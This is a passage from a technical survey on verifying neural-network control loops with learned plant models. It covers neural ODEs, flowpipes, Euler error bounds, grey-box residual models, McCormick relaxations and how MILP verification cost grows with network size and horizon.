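The nearest comparison is between two separate pendulum studies that both used MILPs. Akintunde and colleagues used a learned plant and needed between 77 and 150 seconds for eight steps, or 0.4 seconds of motion. OVERT used enclosed equations and needed 77 seconds for 25 steps, or 2.5 seconds of motion. The learned plant took longer per step, although it should have taken less time if a ReLU plant made verification easier. But the controllers, safety properties and computers also differed, and Akintunde and colleagues used a looser encoding of the ReLUs, so the plant model may not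 be the reason.

A direct test should now be easy to run, because α,β-CROWN accepts both forms of the plant. A fair test would have to add the network's proven error to the loop as a disturbance. Otherwise, the result proved for the network version would be weaker.

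## Continuous-time neural plants and discrete step networks

The dynamics networks described so far predict the state one time step later. A neural ODE (neural ordinary differential equation) instead uses a network f to give the state's rate of change:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where the dot means the derivative with respect to time. This suits physical plants, which move continuously, and the training measurements don't have to be evenly spaced. But predicting a later state now means solving a differential equation, which a verifier can't treat as one more layer.

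### A sampled controller and a moving plant

A digital controller reads the state every δ seconds and holds its output constant until the next reading. Engineers call this a zero-order hold. Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, a paper on a reachability tool, define this kind of loop, which without disturbances is

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), π(x(kδ))) for kδ ≤ t < (k+1)δ.

Let Φ(x, u) be the state after δ seconds if the plant starts at x and the control input stays at u. At the sampling times the loop is x_{k+1} = Φ(x_k, π(x_k)), which has the same form as before, with Φ in place of the dynamics network F. But Φ is the solution of a differential equation and usually has no exact formula. The verifier therefore divides the control period into short intervals and computes a set for each one that contains every state the plant can pass through during that interval. This chain of sets is called a flowpipe, and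 it covers all times, including those between controller updates.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) covers controllers that act continuously instead of once per sampling period. Methods that analyze one control period at a time don't work here, because they would need infinitely many periods. In each cell of the state space, the method replaces the controller with a linear function plus a bounded error, which produces an ordinary differential equation that a flowpipe tool can analyze. It also checks that the flowpipe stays inside the region where this approximation is valid.

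### Taylor models and the Picard step

Many flowpipe tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial, here in time and the initial state, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error.

The method starts from the fact that every solution satisfies

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds,

where the control input is constant and left out. A Picard step puts a guess for x into the integral and gets a better guess. For ẋ = −x, the constant guess x₀ gives x₀ − x₀t, and a second step gives x₀ − x₀t + x₀t²/2. These are the first terms of the exact solution, x₀e^{−t}.

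The tool then has to prove an error bound. Suppose x₀ lies in [−1, 1], the interval lasts 0.1 seconds, and we keep only the polynomial x₀(1 − t). We guess that its error is at most 0.01 and put the polynomial plus this error into the integral. The result is the same polynomial with a new error of at most

0.1²/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.006.

The new error is within the guessed limit, which proves the guess was valid. Repeating the step tightens the limit to about 0.0056, while the true maximum is 0.0048. If we had guessed 0.005, the step would have returned 0.0055, the check would have failed, and the tool would have needed a larger guess.

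Shorter time steps reduce this error, but Goubault and Putot found that they did not necessarily tighten the flowpipe, because the tool also has to simplify its sets more often.

### Alternating network and ODE layers

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) extended NNV to networks that mix ordinary layers with neural ODEs in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They point out that unrolling a control loop with a neural ODE plant produces such a network. Each control period adds the controller's layers followed by one ODE layer.

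The tool passes star sets through the controller. If the neural ODE has no nonlinear activations, its layers reduce to ẋ = Ax + c, and the tool can use star sets for the plant too. For a nonlinear neural ODE, the tool calls CORA, which builds the flowpipe from zonotopes. The result is sound but not complete.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested this on adaptive cruise control, in which a car must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. They used the same neural controller with three plant models. The two learned models kept the known relationships between position, speed and acceleration, and used a network only to predict how the accelerations change.

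| Plant model | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 s |
| Original equations | 14.9 s |
| Neural ODE with tanh activations | 998.7 s |

The tool proved all three loops safe. The original equations gave the smallest reachable sets and the linear model the largest. The tanh network has only 14 neurons, but verifying it took 67 times as long as verifying the equations. This is a rare direct comparison between a plant's equations and a learned model of it, although the benchmark favors the equations because their only nonlinear terms, as listed by Goubault and Putot, are a small multiple of each car's squared speed.

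Adding state variables also increased the computing time. For a damped oscillator, the fastest of four zonotope methods took 34 seconds with no extra state variables, 146 seconds with one and 441 seconds with two. The other three methods exceeded the two-hour limit with two extra variables.

The choice of tool can matter just as much. On a cart-pole modeled as a neural ODE, with an initial uncertainty of only 0.0001, the extended NNV took 835 seconds to compute reachable sets for two seconds of motion. The toolbox JuliaReach took 35.5 seconds and gave tighter sets. Flow* did not finish analyzing any of the nonlinear neural ODEs, though Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that they are not experts in every tool and tried only a few settings for each.

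They also timed six random tanh networks, each containing two neural ODEs with two to five state variables. The runs took from 3 seconds to 20 minutes. They attribute the increase in time mainly to the number of state variables. But the larger networks also had more neurons, and the slowest run was not on the largest network, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

### Keeping the controller and the flowpipe connected

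Flowpipe tools and network verifiers represent sets differently, and converting one representation to the other can lose the correlation between the state and the control input. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN usually converted the Taylor model to a box before bounding the controller.

Shen and Chou avoid this with the affine sets they also use in discrete time, x = c + Az + r, where z represents the initial state and r is a small remainder. Such a set is already a Taylor model with a linear polynomial. At each controller update, CROWN bounds the control input by a linear function of the same variables z. The tool then adds the control input to the state as extra variables whose rate of change is zero, and uses Picard steps to propagate the state and input together over the control period. The flowpipe therefore preserves the dependence of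 the control input on the state.

The same interface works when the plant is also a network. For the robot that pushes a T-shaped object, Shen and Chou trained a neural ODE with two hidden layers of 64 units, then used it to train a controller of the same size.

Long horizons were harder. Shen and Chou tested them on a quadrotor with a neural controller and known equations of motion. They compared the volume of the computed sets with the volume found by dense sampling.

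| Horizon, relative to the original | 1× | 3× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median volume ratio, no splitting | 1.86 | 3.83 | 18.6 |
| Median volume ratio, eight pieces | 1.92 | 3.83 | 6.24 |

These medians leave out the trajectories for which the analysis failed completely. Without splitting, the computed sets became infinitely large for 42% of trajectories. Splitting the initial set along the quadrotor's three orientation angles reduced that share to 24%.

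The tangent of the pitch angle in the quadrotor's equations may be part of the cause, since a tangent also gave Cai and colleagues an infinite bound. A neural plant avoids this problem, but Shen and Chou don't report the long-horizon test for their neural ODE plant, so the failure rate for a continuous-time loop of two networks is unknown.

Interval methods are simpler and faster, but their bounds are looser. On the quadrotor's equations, the interval tool immrax was slightly faster than Shen and Chou's tool but returned infinite sets in up to 95% of trials. In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) choose boxes that are looser than CORA's zonotopes but faster to compute.

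### Why ReLUs stop helping

In discrete time, a loop of ReLU networks is piecewise linear, so a MILP or SMT solver can treat it exactly. In continuous time, a single ReLU is enough to break this. Consider the plant

ẋ = u + ReLU(x),

with the control input held at u = 1 for one second. A state that starts below zero rises at speed 1 until it reaches zero. After that the ReLU is on, and the state accelerates. Solving the two parts gives

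| Initial state x₀ | State after one second |
|---|---|
| x₀ ≤ −1 | x₀ + 1 |
| −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0 | e^{1+x₀} − 1 |
| x₀ ≥ 0 | e(1 + x₀) − 1 |

The function is affine in the first and last rows because those trajectories stay on one side of zero. It is curved in the middle row because the starting state affects when the ReLU turns on. Therefore, no MILP can encode the function exactly, even though the network inside the differential equation is piecewise linear.

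In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a ReLU neural ODE to approximate known equations and prove a bound on its error with an SMT solver. They then convert it to a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between modes with different dynamics. Each on-off pattern of the neurons becomes one mode, with affine dynamics plus the error bound as a disturbance. The tool SpaceEx can then build flowpipes with methods designed for affine dynamics.

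This performed about as well as Flow* on standard benchmarks. It also worked on some equations that Flow* can't handle, in which rates of change can vary infinitely fast. But it still requires computing a flowpipe, which *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) identifies as the bottleneck. Abate and colleagues add that hybrid-automaton tools are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes, and even a modest ReLU network can exceed that number. Complete methods exist only under strict conditions, even for linear dynamics.

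Some flowpipe methods, such as Goubault and Putot's tool and the method of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, exclude ReLUs because they assume smooth activations in the differential equation.

### Replacing the differential equation with Euler steps

Euler's method approximates a differential equation by assuming that the rate of change stays constant for a short time h:

x(t + h) ≈ x + h f(x, u).

If f is a ReLU network, so is the right-hand side. We multiply the last layer of f by h and add a skip connection that carries x to the output. Residual networks (ResNets) have the same form, since each block adds its output to its input.

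To cover a control period of K Euler steps, we join K copies of this network. The controller runs once, and all K copies receive the same control input. The result is an ordinary composed step network, which any verifier for ReLU networks can analyze. But a proof about it doesn't yet apply to the neural ODE, because Euler's method introduces an error at every step.

To bound this error, suppose the state changes at a speed of at most M, and f changes by at most L per unit of change in the state. After s seconds, the true rate of change differs from its starting value by at most LMs. Adding up these differences over the step gives an error of at most

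LMh²/2.

If the verifier allows a disturbance of this size at every Euler step, the resulting bounds also hold for the neural ODE at the end of each step. The derivation doesn't require f to be differentiable, so it works for ReLU networks.

M must hold for every state the true solution visits, but we do not yet know those states. We can assume a rough limit and check it afterwards. In the example above, let x₀ range from −1 to 0 and assume the state stays below 2 for the whole second. Then M = 3 and L = 1.

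| Euler steps per second | Euler's largest state | Total error allowance | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.500 | none |
| 10 | 1.594 | 0.239 | 1.833 |
| 100 | 1.705 | 0.026 | 1.730 |

The true maximum is e − 1, or about 1.718. With one step, the limit is 2.5, which is above the assumed 2, so the argument fails. With ten or a hundred steps, the limit is below 2 and confirms the assumption, but a hundred steps require a hundred copies of the plant network for every second of motion.

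Leaving out the error allowance can change the answer. Goubault and Putot analyzed the underpowered car in a valley both as a differential equation and as a discrete system, the equation's Euler approximation with h = 1. Both versions had the same initial set and a sigmoid controller with two layers of 200 neurons. Their tool computes an over-approximation and an inner approximation, which contains only values that the loop can definitely reach.

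After 75 seconds, the discrete car could reach every position from −0.825 to −0.730. The over-approximation for the continuous car ran from −0.782 to −0.647. The discrete car can therefore reach positions that the continuous car cannot reach at that time, and this difference can't come from loose bounds.

In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) derive a tighter error bound for smooth networks. They write the error of one Euler step with h = 1 as ½ f′(x) f(x), evaluated at some state along the true path, where f′ is the matrix of derivatives of f. They then enclose all possible values of this expression in a set. Adding this set to the ResNet's reachable set over-approximates the neural ODE's reachable set, and adding its negative to the neural ODE's reachable set over-approximates the ResNet's. A user can therefore verify either model and transfer the result to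 the other.

For a tanh neural ODE with five state variables, the new bound put the error at no more than 0.064 in any variable, while an earlier formula based on a Lipschitz constant gave 0.64. Because the new error set also has a different width for each variable, its volume was about 16 million times smaller. The new bound was tight enough to prove both models safe, while the earlier one was too loose to prove this for either model.

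In an interview in AIhub's *Formal verification for safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2026), Sayed says the idea came mainly from the lack of verification tools for neural ODEs. But the method first computes a flowpipe for the neural ODE over the whole step, and a user could check safety directly with that flowpipe. The method would save more work with short steps, because the factor h² then makes even a rough enclosure good enough. Sayed and colleagues take one step of length 1 and leave ReLU networks to future work.

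Methods more accurate than Euler's need fewer steps. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) notes that Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate f several times per step, give tighter error bounds. They also produce a ReLU network when applied to a ReLU neural ODE. But their usual error bounds require higher derivatives of f, so those bounds don't hold for steps in which a neuron switches on or off.

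### Between the samples

Even a step network with no error at the sampling times can miss a failure between them. Consider a frictionless oscillator that completes one cycle per second, with position p and suitably scaled velocity q:

ṗ = 2πq, q̇ = −2πp.

Suppose we record an oscillator's state once per second, and it is always back where it started. The exact step map is then the identity, F(x) = x. A dynamics network trained on these recordings would predict that the state never changes and would fit every data point perfectly.

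Suppose the oscillator starts with q = 0 and p between 0.9 and 1, and positions below −0.5 are unsafe. A complete verifier will prove the learned model safe for any horizon, but the real position falls below −0.9 half a second after the start. Collecting more data at the same rate wouldn't reveal the failure, but a flowpipe for the differential equation would, because it follows the state around the whole cycle.

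Sampling more often helps if we know a limit on the acceleration. The earlier error bound for replacing a sine with straight lines then limits how far the position can be from the straight line between two samples. For the oscillator, this distance is at most 4.9/n² with n samples per cycle. A straight line has its lowest point at one of its ends, so if every sampled position is at least 4.9/n² above the unsafe limit, the position never crosses that limit between samples. This margin is about 0.05 at ten samples per cycle, but at one sample per cycle it is 4.9, which is more than twice the oscillator's full range of motion and too large to be useful.

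The limit on acceleration has to come from physics or a continuous-time model, because a step network describes only the sampled states. But with a ReLU step network, a complete verifier can always determine whether the model is safe at the sampled times, and it returns a failing trajectory if there is one. A flowpipe covers every moment but may be too loose to determine whether the loop is safe. Inner approximations can prove that a continuous loop is unsafe, but several that Goubault and Putot computed were empty for some state variables.

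### When a neural ODE is really a step network

Training a neural ODE also involves numerical steps, because the training program has to solve the equation to compare the model's predictions with the data. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODE classifiers with steps of different sizes and then tested them with more accurate solvers in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* Accuracy stayed the same if the training steps were small enough, but dropped sharply if they were too large, because the network had learned to compensate for the training solver's errors.

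The same thing can happen with a plant model. Suppose we fit a neural ODE to the earlier loop, which rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, using one Euler step of length 1 for each rotation. Euler's method computes x + f(x), so a perfect fit is f(x) = Rx − x, where R is the rotation matrix. But the exact solution of ẋ = Rx − x spirals inward, shrinking by about a quarter in each unit of time. After eight units it is less than 10% of its original size, while the real system has made a full turn without shrinking. A sound flowpipe would therefore prove that the oscillation dies out, which holds for the differential equation but not for the plant.

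In such a case, the verifier should analyze the solver's steps instead of the differential equation. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) does this with linear bound propagation. The main obstacle is that many solvers adapt their step size to the input, so a set of inputs leads to infinitely many sequences of steps. Zeqiri and colleagues allow the step size to change only by a fixed factor, such as 2, and merge sequences that reach the same time with the same step size. The number of solver steps to analyze then grows roughly with the square of the total time instead of exponentially.

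They tested this on image classification and time-series forecasting, and they criticize Manzanas Lopez and colleagues for ignoring the solver. The criticism is fair for a classifier, which runs its solver every time someone uses it. A physical plant runs no solver, so the model to verify is the one that better predicts the plant's motion. The user can find out which one does by repeating the model's predictions on held-out data with much smaller solver steps. If the predictions get worse, only the step network with the original step size fits the data, and its proofs cover only the sampling times. If they stay as accurate, the differential equation is a reasonable model, and a flowpipe can also cover the time between samples.

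## Plants that combine physics equations with a neural residual

A dynamics network or neural ODE trained from scratch has to learn everything about the plant, including facts the engineer already knows, such as that a position changes at a rate equal to the velocity. A grey-box model keeps the known equations and uses a network only for what they leave out:

x⁺ = f_known(x, u) + r(x, u).

Engineers call the network r the residual. To train it, they subtract the known equations' prediction from each recorded next state and fit r to the difference. For a quadrotor, this difference can come from errors in the assumed mass, inertia and arm length, from the motors and propellers, and from air drag at high speed (*Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*, 2026).

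The simplest known part is f_known = x, which means only that the state changes little in one step. Nagabandi and colleagues used it by training a network to predict the change in state. In continuous time, a model that mixes known equations with trainable terms is called a universal differential equation. *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism--AI Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes such models for biological systems whose mechanisms are only partly understood.

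Schoellig and colleagues describe an alternative to neural residuals that uses weighted sums of fixed functions, which linear regression can fit. They recommend networks when little prior knowledge is available, but add that networks make closed-loop guarantees harder to obtain.

### How the known equations affect the verifier

If the controller and the residual are both ReLU networks, the known part determines which verifiers can treat the loop exactly.

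| Known part | Example | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Speed and distance of a braking car | Stays piecewise linear, so MILP, SMT and exact set methods apply |
| Contains products | Speed times turning rate in a car | Needs linear bounds on each product, or a solver that splits the ranges of the factors |
| Contains sines and cosines | Gravity on a pendulum | Needs bounds on each curve, which leave a gap that shrinks with splitting |

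An affine known part Ax + Bu adds no unstable neurons, because the verifier can merge it with the last layer of the residual. The emergency braking system of Tran and colleagues has this form, so they could use exact star sets. They could not have done so with a tanh residual, even with an affine known part.

The residual can also introduce sines and cosines into the model. If a network predicts the air's force on a quadrotor in the quadrotor's own frame of reference, the model has to rotate this force into the ground's frame, which multiplies the network's outputs by sines and cosines of the orientation angles.

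### Exact kinematics and learned accelerations

Mechanical systems have a natural division between known and unknown. Velocity determines how position changes, whatever the forces are, so only the acceleration needs a learned term. With time step h, position p and velocity v, a common form is

v⁺ = v + h [a_known(x, u) + r(x, u)],

p⁺ = p + h (v + v⁺)/2.

The second equation is exact if the acceleration stays constant during the step. If the acceleration changes at a rate of at most J, the position is off by at most h³J/12. For a step h of 0.05 seconds and a J of 100 m/s³, this bound is about a millimeter.

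This form makes the network smaller. A cart-pole residual needs two outputs instead of four, and it can leave out the cart's position as an input, because the forces are the same everywhere on the track. In PyTorch, one step of the joined loop is:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    p, v = x[:, :2], x[:, 2:]          # positions, velocities
    u = self.pi(x)
    z = torch.cat([x[:, 1:], u], dim=1)  # all but the cart's position
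    v_next = v + self.h * (self.a_known(z) + self.r(z))
    p_next = p + self.h * (v + v_next) / 2
    return torch.cat([p_next, v_next], dim=1)
```

The code assumes that the state lists the cart's position, the pole's angle and then the two velocities.

Exact kinematics also limits how model error spreads. If each step adds at most ε of error to the predicted velocity, and we ignore how the loop amplifies or damps errors, the position is off by at most hεT²/2 after T steps of length h. For thirty steps of 0.05 seconds, that is 22.5ε. If the network also predicted the position, with the same error limit per step, this could add another 30ε.

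The position update is affine for a cart on a track or a pole that turns about one axis. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, the rates of change of roll, pitch and yaw depend on the angles through sines, cosines and a tangent. The engineer still doesn't need to learn these relationships from data, but the verifier has to bound them.

### Bounding a product

Let y range from a to b and z from c to d. Both y − a and z − c are at least zero, so their product is too. Expanding (y − a)(z − c) ≥ 0 gives a linear lower bound on yz, and the other pairs of limits give three more bounds:

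yz ≥ cy + az − ac

yz ≥ dy + bz − bd

yz ≤ cy + bz − bc

yz ≤ dy + az − ad

These are the McCormick bounds, and α,β-CROWN uses them for multiplication. The gap between the product and the first bound is exactly (y − a)(z − c). Using the better of the two lower bounds at each point, the largest gap is

(b − a)(d − c)/4,

a quarter of the product of the two ranges. It occurs at the center of the box, and the upper bounds have the same largest gap. *Exact Spinal Optima and Numerical Bounds for the Single-Root Maximum Overhang Problem* (2026), a paper on stacking blocks over the edge of a table, uses this formula to measure how loose its relaxation is.

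For example, suppose a car's forward speed is between 9 and 11 meters per second and its turning rate is between −0.2 and 0.2 radians per second. Their product is a sideways acceleration of up to 2.2 meters per second squared. The McCormick bounds on this product are off by at most 2 × 0.4/4 = 0.2 meters per second squared, which changes the sideways velocity by at most 0.01 meters per second over a step of 0.05 seconds. Halving both ranges reduces the maximum error to a quarter.

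A MILP can impose all four inequalities, but a backward pass can use only one lower and one upper plane. With the first lower bound alone, the gap is largest at the corner where y = b and z = d, where it equals the product of the two ranges. In the car example that is 0.8, compared with 0.2 when both lower bounds are used. Li and colleagues note that any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid. An equal average reduces the worst gap from 0.8 to 0.4, and the verifier can adjust the weights the same way it adjusts the slopes of ReLU bounds.

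A solver can close the gap by splitting the ranges of y and z and computing new bounds on each piece, a method called spatial branch and bound. This works best when the ranges start narrow, which can depend on how the engineer writes the equations. In the block-stacking problem, one factor is an absolute position, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows with the square of the problem's size. According to the paper, measuring positions from the blocks' centers would confine that factor to a small fixed range.

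Bounding each product separately also ignores relationships between products that share a variable. Boland, Dey and colleagues (2015), in *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull*, studied random sums of products of n variables, each between 0 and 1. They proved that, with probability approaching one as n grows, the gap between the McCormick upper and lower bounds is at least √n/4 times the gap between the tightest possible convex bounds. Since √n/4 exceeds 1 only for n above 16, the result is of little use for a single robot with twelve state variables.

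### Keeping the residual in the graph

A user whose tool accepts only one network may be tempted to compute the range of r and treat the residual as an unknown disturbance within that range. This is sound but can be very loose. Suppose the known equations and the controller leave the state unchanged, the residual is r = −0.3x, and x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. The model is

x⁺ = x + r.

The residual ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, so replacing it with an interval puts the next state in [−1.3, 1.3]. In the joined graph, x⁺ = 0.7x, so the next state lies in [−0.7, 0.7]. Using an interval discards the residual's correlation with the state, as does analyzing the controller separately. The interval also stops being valid after one step, because the computed states extend beyond [−1, 1], where the user bounded r. If the user recomputes the interval at every step, the computed range of states has a half-width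 of 3.71 after five steps, compared with a true value of 0.17.

*A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) uses CROWN to compute affine bounds on a controller. Similar bounds on the residual would recover x⁺ = 0.7x here.

The interval form does let a user apply tools that were built for known equations. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, consider loops of the form

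x⁺ = x + δ [F(x) + π(x) + e],

where F stands for known nonlinear equations, π is a ReLU controller, δ is the time step and e can be any vector in a fixed set E. The tool encloses F in polyhedra and encodes these in a MILP. If E contains every value that the residual can take in the region where the loop operates, a safety proof also covers the grey-box loop.

Their method also works backward. It looks for states that must reach a goal whatever e is, or states that may reach an unsafe set for some e. Replacing the residual with an interval makes both results worse. If the goal in the example is [−0.5, 0.5], the joined graph guarantees that every state up to 0.71 from zero reaches it in one step, while the interval guarantees this only up to 0.2. If [−0.5, 0.5] were instead unsafe, the method would flag every state up to 0.8 from zero as dangerous when using the interval, although only those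 up to 0.71 are.

An interval is good enough when the residual is small and the rest of the loop damps its effect. If the known equations and the controller together halve the state at every step, and the residual never exceeds 0.01, then the state eventually settles within 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02 of zero.

Another option is to limit how much the residual can change with the state. If the known loop changes by at most *a* per unit of change in the state, and the residual by at most *L*, the whole loop changes by at most *a* + *L*. With *a* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.3, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by at least 20% at every step, whatever the sign of the residual's slope. With *a* = 1, as in x⁺ = x + r, the bound is at least 1 and can't show that trajectories converge, so the verifier needs the joined graph.

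Several control methods limit how fast the learned residual can change. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) describes two earlier systems, NeuralLander and NeuralSwarm, whose designers enforced smoothness in the residual to obtain stability guarantees. *Stable Fiber-Koopman Residual Dynamics for Environment-Constrained Robust Control* (2026) constrains the matrix of the residual's derivatives and uses a separate condition to keep the rest of the model stable. The drawback is that the trained residual can't fit a real effect that changes faster than the limit allows.

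### A cart-pole with a learned residual

Chen and colleagues tested a grey-box loop in their second cart-pole experiment. The plant model is

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + r(x_t, u_t) + w_t,

where A and B come from linearizing the cart-pole's equations at the origin and w_t is a disturbance. The residual is a tanh network with five inputs (the four state variables and the force), 50 hidden neurons and four outputs, so it corrects the positions as well as the velocities. They trained it on samples from the cart-pole's equations. The controller is a ReLU network with four inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output. It imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each force by planning several steps ahead.

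The pole starts at a lean of between 15 and 18 degrees, and the cart starts anywhere within a 30-centimeter range. Chen and colleagues used backward linear bound propagation to bound three steps, or 0.15 seconds, of motion. The one-shot analysis took 2.22 seconds and the recursive analysis took 1.01 seconds. The one-shot boxes were tighter, but both analyses became too loose after the third step.

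This horizon is much shorter than the 30 steps in their first cart-pole experiment, but the residual may not be the reason, because the first experiment also used the tighter linear programming relaxation and had no disturbance. In the second, the disturbance alone makes even the exact range of the pole's angle at least 0.1 radians wide after one step, twice its initial width. Chen and colleagues attribute the short horizon to the weaker relaxation. Since the known part is affine, a ReLU residual would have made the whole loop piecewise linear, so a MILP could have computed the exact ranges.

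### A network shifted to fix the equilibrium

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used a plant model that looks like a grey-box model but contains almost no physics:

x⁺ = φ(x, u) − φ(x*, u*) + x*.

Here φ is a trained network, x* is the state in which the robot should come to rest, and u* is the control input that holds it there. The only known fact built into the model is that a robot at x* with input u* stays at x*. When x = x* and u = u*, the two network terms cancel and x⁺ = x*, however badly φ fits the data.

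Proving that the loop converges to x* requires a model that doesn't drift at all there, so the model's output is shifted to keep it exactly at x*. The controller has the same kind of shift, so it outputs exactly u* at x*. The shifts only add constants, so the loop stays piecewise linear. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, and a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) encodes each leaky ReLU with one binary variable.

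| Robot | State variables | Hidden layers of φ | Hidden layers of the controller | Mean squared error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 and 5 | 2 and 2 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 7 and 7 | 6 and 4 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10 and 10 | 16 and 8 | about 10⁻⁴ |

The 3D quadrotor's model has about a hundred times the squared error of the other models because a more accurate network would have been too large for the MILP solver. The proof relies on a quantity that must fall at every step, and it always fell when Dai and colleagues simulated the learned model. When they used the quadrotor's original equations, it sometimes rose because the shift had removed the model's error only at the resting state. The quadrotor still reached its goal in all their simulations.

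### Choosing between a grey-box and a fully neural plant

The team behind α,β-CROWN created two benchmarks for the annual verification competition that require a stability proof for a neural controller on a 2D quadrotor. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a version that keeps the quadrotor's nonlinear equations in the graph. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues describe a version in which a shallow ReLU network replaces the equations, so that ReLU is the only nonlinear operation. Verifiers that can't handle a sine can attempt the newer version, but proofs about it apply only to the approximation. The two versions also use different controllers and test regions, so we can't tell from their results which kind of plant is easier to verify.

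A fully neural plant is most attractive when the user needs an exact answer from a MILP or SMT solver. In Dai and colleagues' 3D quadrotor example, however, the solver limited the size of the network and therefore its accuracy. With a grey-box model, the network has less to learn and can be smaller for the same accuracy. If the known part is affine, the loop is still piecewise linear, so these solvers can still give an exact answer.

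The grey-box form also makes it easier to bound the model's error. If the real plant is f_known plus an unknown effect d, and the model is f_known plus the neural residual r, the known part cancels and the error is d − r. To extend an error bound from the data points to the states between them, the engineer needs a limit on how fast d changes rather than how fast the whole plant changes. For air drag, physics may supply such a limit.

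A small network doesn't guarantee a short computation. In the cruise control test by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the learned part of the plant was a very small tanh network, but the analysis took far longer than with the original equations. That analysis used flowpipes in continuous time, and a ReLU residual in discrete time may behave quite differently.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a neural controller for a quadrotor model with known equations and ten state variables, and proved that trajectories within a certain region converge. Training and proof together took less than ten minutes, not counting compilation. The model has no neural residual, but the method already propagates linear bounds through the neural controller, so adding a residual to the plant model would not require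 a new kind of analysis.

Much of the recent work on residuals aims to improve flight or driving performance. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning* reports that its method matches the tracking accuracy of an earlier residual method on quadrotors in close formation, with a twentieth of the computation. *Stable Fiber-Koopman Residual Dynamics* cites a vehicle controller whose residual model reduced sideways tracking error by up to 69%. Neither figure measures how hard the loop is to verify.

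If the known part contains sines or products, a user who still wants a MILP can enclose that part in piecewise linear bounds, as OVERT does, and encode a ReLU residual exactly in the same program. This encoding adds a proven error margin to the known equations, but it keeps every correlation between the state, the controller and the residual.

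## How cost grows with the dynamics network and the horizon

A grey-box plant can use a smaller network than a fully neural one. How much time this saves depends on the verifier, and on things that have nothing to do with network size, such as the width of the initial set. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), an early MILP study, found that running time depended mostly on the size of the state space searched, the number of variables (especially binary ones) and the number of constraints. In a closed loop, five quantities determine the cost:

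| Quantity | Exact MILP, SMT and set methods | Backward bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer, n | One more possible case split per unstable neuron | Time grows as n³ |
| Layers per step, L | Later layers can cut existing regions again | Time grows as L² |
| Horizon, T | Same effect as adding layers | Time grows as T² if unrolled, as T with a cut after every step |
| State variables, d | Number of regions can grow very quickly with d | Small effect, unless the verifier splits the initial set |
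| Share of unstable neurons | Sets the number of binary variables | Looser bounds, but about the same time per pass |

### Counting binary variables

Suppose a controller has 200 ReLUs in two layers of 100, and a dynamics network has 400 in four layers of 100. Each ReLU may need a binary variable at every step, so a MILP for 20 steps has up to

(200 + 400) × 20 = 12,000

binary variables. That program covers only step 20, and a safety proof has to cover the earlier steps too. Separate programs for steps 1 to 20 contain 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 copies of the loop, with up to 126,000 binaries in total.

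Twelve thousand binary variables have 2^12,000 possible settings, a number with more than 3,600 digits, but almost none can occur. Stable neurons need no binary variable, and the unstable ones all depend on the same initial state, so they can't switch independently. In the running example, the 40 ReLUs across 20 steps have about a trillion possible settings, but only two occur, one for positive initial states and one for negative ones.

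The number of linear regions inside the initial set is a better guide to verification time. If a MILP solver fixes the neurons in order from the first layer, a partial setting stays feasible only if some initial state produces it, so the solver never has more open branches than there are regions. It may have far fewer, because the relaxation can rule out many regions at once. Exact star-set analysis, by contrast, creates a separate piece for every region.

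### How many regions there can be

Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary: a point if there is one state variable, a line if there are two, a hyperplane in general. In d dimensions, n flat boundaries make at most

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Three lines, for example, cut a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, although three neurons have eight on-off settings. For 100 neurons and the cart-pole's four state variables, the limit is about 4.1 million, compared with about 10³⁰ settings.

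Within each of these regions the first layer is affine, so the second layer's neurons also switch along flat boundaries there. They can cut each region into at most R(n, d) pieces. A network with m layers of n neurons therefore has at most

R(n, d)^m

regions. The loop above has 120 layers after 20 steps, which gives a limit of about 10^793. This is far below 2^12,000 but still useless in practice, because it assumes that every layer cuts every existing region into as many pieces as possible.

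Whether regions multiply like this depends on how the loop moves its states. Consider

x⁺ = 1 − 2|x| = 1 + 2x − 4 ReLU(x),

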